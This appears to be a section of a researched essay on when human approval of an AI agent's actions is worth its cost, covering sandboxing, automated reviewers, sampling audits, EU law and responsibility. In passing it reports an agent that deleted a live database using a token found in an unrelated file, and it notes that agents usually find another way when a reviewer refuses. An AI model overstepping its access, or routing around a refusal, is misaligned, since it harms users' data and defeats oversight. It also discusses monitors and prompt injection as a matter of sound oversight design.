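Suppose the developer from the first example asks an agent to correct the shop's shipping charges and deploy the new version. The agent takes 30 steps. In the first arrangement, a person approves every one.

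In the second, the developer approves a short plan, and the agent then works in a sandbox without access to live customer data. The agent can read files and edit the project without approval, and a narrow allow rule lets it run the test command. An automated reviewer checks the package installation, the commit and the upload of the new branch. A separate rule always sends the deployment to the developer for approval.

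| Step | Times | Human decisions with a prompt at every step | Human decisions with the combined methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Read and search files | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Edit project files | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Run tests | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Install, commit and upload | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Deploy to production | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 30 | 2 |

The two remaining decisions take longer than a click. The deployment request shows the changed lines, the test results, and the old and new charges for a few sample orders, so the developer can compare the finished work with the plan. If each decision takes five minutes, the two cost $10 together, compared with $30 for 30 one-minute reviews. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the automated reviewer would wrongly refuse one of the three actions it checks in about one task in 80, and the agent would usually find another way.

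With a prompt at every step, the deployment request comes after 29 others. If each of those lowers the catch rate by 0.2 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the developer's chance of catching a bad deployment falls by almost six points. In the second arrangement, only the plan comes before the deployment request. Two practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that planning could slow down small changes. A developer who skipped the plan for this change would only have to decide on the deployment.

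## Reasons to keep a gate that fails the cost test

In the shipping-charge example, the combined methods spared the developer 29 of the 30 step-by-step approvals, most of which would fail the cost test. But the test relies on a team's estimates of p and L, and it leaves out legal duties and who is responsible for mistakes. People who want to keep such gates argue that the worst losses may not have happened yet, that only users know what they want, that gates provide the data used to make the estimates, and that somebody has to be responsible.

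### Losses larger than any so far

A team usually estimates L from mistakes it has already seen. If most mistakes are cheap and a few are ruinous, its records may contain only the cheap ones. Suppose 199 of every 200 wrong server commands cost $100 to fix, and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $5,100, but a team that has seen 50 mistakes has a 78% chance of having seen only the $100 kind, and it will then estimate L at $100. If 1% of commands are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, each $1 review will seem to prevent 50 cents of loss when it prevents about $25.

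Published figures can have the same weakness. Anthropic warned that the low average risk it found can obscure the riskiest deployments. Its analysis also left out any group of actions that too few customers performed, so it might omit rare, dangerous uses.

This is a good reason to review commands on a live server, where one mistake can destroy a database, but not to review actions that can't cause a large loss. An edit made in a sandbox does no damage until somebody deploys it, so one review of the deployment guards against the same loss as 100 reviews of edits. The team should therefore consider what an action could do with the agent's present access, as well as the losses such actions have caused so far. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the team should keep the gate or, preferably, remove the access that makes the loss possible.

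However, this reply holds only if the team knows what its agent can access. PocketOS did not know this, and its agent deleted the live database with a token it found in an unrelated file. A cautious team might want to review every edit in case one causes a disaster in a way nobody foresaw.

Suppose such a disaster would cost $1 million. In the earlier example, reviewing an edit costs $1 in time and another $1 because it makes the reviewer more likely to miss a bad migration. If the reviewer catches 5% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, the review is worthwhile only if at least one edit in about 25,000 would cause a disaster. At 100 edits per working day, that is roughly one disaster a year, and the team would have noticed. If the reviewer caught 50% of faults, one disaster in ten years would justify the reviews, and few teams could rule out that rate from their own records.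 The argument for reviewing every edit therefore depends on the reviewer being attentive, which is hard when reading 100 edits a day.

### Whether only the user can settle what the user wants

Wang and colleagues argue that people must take part in an agent's security decisions because the central question is whether an action matches the user's intent. Their five reasons support different kinds of participation.

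The first reason to keep such a gate is that prompts can be vague. A model that checks an agent's actions against the user's request has little to check against if the request was "fix this bug". A request can also authorise too much. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions unintentionally authorises any instructions an attacker has put there. The user can address both problems before the work starts by approving a plan or stating what the agent must leave alone.

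Some of what the agent needs to know is missing from the request, and no model can work it out, however capable. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on software tasks by up to 74%. This is strong evidence for letting agents ask questions but much weaker evidence for requiring approval, because a user can't tell the agent which of two designs they prefer by clicking "allow". Approval helps when the user sees that an action, such as opening a folder of salary records, goes beyond a limit they never thought to mention.

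Their third reason is that using one language model to guard another is circular, because hidden instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead the model that checks it. Restricting what the checking model sees reduces this risk, but Wang and colleagues reply that models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. This is an argument against relying only on an automated reviewer. A sandbox avoids the circularity as a human reviewer does, and it isn't subject to fatigue. People can be misled too, especially if they see only the agent's own description of a command.

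Wang and colleagues also argue that a direct statement of intent is more reliable than a model's guess. Their example is a rule that allows the agent to read only files in the project folder. A program can enforce that rule exactly, whereas a model would have to judge whether reading a system file was relevant to the task. This is the most convincing of the five reasons, and it supports setting limits in advance. A click on "allow" is also a direct statement, but it is weak evidence of what the user wants if they haven't read the request.

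Finally, they point to industry practice, since all 21 products they examined relied on people in some way. They call this a natural experiment, but it has no measure of harm, so it can't show whether the companies' choice worked.

A user who sets limits in advance can't foresee everything an agent will need, because new subtasks come up during the work. When researchers had a language model write the safety rules for agents, it produced only about 71% of the rules needed. Limits also tend to loosen, since each click on "always allow" widens them, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that help the user narrow them again. Some decisions therefore have to wait until the agent is working, and it is sensible for the user to make them when the agent asks to go outside a limit.

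Wang and colleagues don't propose asking for approval of every action either, because they say constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose approving low-risk actions automatically and asking about high-risk ones. RTBAS, a research system of this kind, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments, with only a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness. Wang and colleagues also suggest looking for ambiguities in a task before the agent begins, when the user is already thinking about what to ask for.

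They expect better models to make fewer mistakes but still need people, because missing information and circular checking don't depend on a model's ability. The point about missing information is hard to dispute, but a user can supply that information in a sentence at the start, and approving 30 steps one by one may never reveal it.

### What a team learns from its gates

A team needs to know how often its agent is wrong, and a gate leaves a record of what reviewers refused. If the team removes the gate, it may not notice when p rises, for example because a new model handles refunds worse than the old one.

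However, the log from a busy gate is poor evidence of p. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, and the reviewer refuses 13.6% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and 2% of the right ones. The log will show refusals for about 2.1% of actions, and more than nine in ten of those refusals will be mistaken. The log also contains no information about L, because refused actions never run.

A careful check of a random sample gives a better estimate for less work. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a team needs a sample of about:

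n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of about 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,520. An agent that makes 100 edits per working day makes about 25,000 a year, so the team would check about six a day to reach 1,520 over the year. If each check takes five minutes and costs $5, the year's checks cost about $7,600. Approving every edit at $1 each would cost $25,000.

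A smaller sample is enough if the team only wants to know whether the error rate is below 1%. If it checks 299 edits and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors in 299 edits. But even an agent with a 0.5% error rate has only a 22% chance of making none, so one or two errors in 299 edits don't show that an agent's error rate is above 1%.

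The estimate is sound only if a program picks the actions at random from all those the agent took. If staff choose which ones to check, they may pick the interesting ones, and a sample of only the actions that a trigger flagged will overstate the error rate. The checker also has to find the errors, and someone who reads six edits a day with the results in front of them is more likely to do so than someone who approves 100 in advance.

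Sampling is slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If a new model raised the rate from 1% to 3%, six checks a day would find about one error a week instead of one every three weeks, and the team might need a month or two to be sure. The team can speed this up by checking more just after a change to the system. With 30 checks a day for two weeks, it would expect nine errors at the higher rate and three at the lower one.

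Sampling is little help with rare actions. A team that runs one production migration per working day would need six years to collect 1,520.

### What European law requires

A legal duty to have a person decide would settle the matter whatever the cost test showed. Two European laws are the usual candidates.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but a coding agent that corrects a shop's delivery charges normally would not.

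The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Approval before each action is one way to meet these duties, but Article 14 does not generally require it.

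The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a name. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities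 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is the standard example. The article makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

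Article 22 comes closer to requiring approval, but it concerns decisions about people, not an agent's individual steps. If an agent makes 40 tool calls while assessing a loan application, a person has to decide on the loan unless an exception applies, but doesn't have to approve any of the calls. Where an exception applies, human review can come after the decision.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employee who approves every recommended refusal would therefore give a bank little protection against a complaint.

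The EU may change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises the European Commission for proposing to change that. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped the Commission's changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing article remains in force.

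### Whether the law should require approval

The best-known criticism of oversight mandates is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the mandates do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies or their suppliers avoid blame. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

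Anthropic opposes any rule that a person must approve every action. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. OpenAI's Model Spec also warns against trivial confirmations. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but their argument is worth considering because it agrees with Green's and with decades of alarm research by people who had no commercial interest in agents.

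Anthropic's advice covers every field, but its evidence on how users supervise agents comes from a coding product. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer can't run a test on a contract, so they might reasonably prefer to approve each clause.

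*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The paper itself argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Neither position requires a human to approve every action. An agent that needs approval before it moves money or deletes records is not fully autonomous, even if it edits files freely.

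Anthropic also accepts some approval requirements. Its account of trustworthy agents describes a user who always lets Claude read their calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. The disagreement is mostly about who should decide which actions need approval, and whether the law should set one rule for everyone.

A regulator could avoid locking a useless gate in place by testing whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure this. A gate whose requests nobody reads would pass a checklist that covered only whether the gate existed, but it would fail if the regulator planted 50 faulty actions and counted how many the reviewers stopped. Such tests would cost more, so they make most sense for systems that decide on people's jobs, loans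 or medical care.

### Responsibility for a click

A gate also logs who approved each action, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. Supporters of gates say this gives the customer someone to hold accountable and the reviewer a reason to take care. The earlier experiments on shared monitoring give some support to the claim about taking care, at least where reviewers expect feedback on their own performance.

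But blaming the reviewer is fair only if they could have prevented the harm. To do that, they needed to see what the action would do, have time to think about it, know enough to judge it and be free to refuse. A developer who is asked to approve a one-line command every two minutes, under pressure to finish by the evening, may not meet most of these conditions. If most people in the same position would have clicked "allow", as most of Anthropic's testers did, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the approval process.

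The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A company may find a gate that puts an employee in this position useful even if it prevents no harm, because the company can use the log to blame the employee. This benefits the company but not the customer, so it shouldn't count in the gate's favour.

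The law has not made the reviewer's position much clearer. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft AI Act for giving little attention to the responsibilities of the people who carry out oversight. It warned that Article 14 might fail in police departments, for example, and harm fundamental rights.

A team can assign responsibility without requiring a reviewer to approve every action. It can also record who chose the $500 payment cap, who gave the agent access to the live database, and who decided that one developer should answer 200 requests a day. Those people usually had more time and information than the reviewer did. The reviewer can then fairly answer for the few decisions that remain, such as whether to approve a deployment when the request shows the old and new delivery charges side by side.
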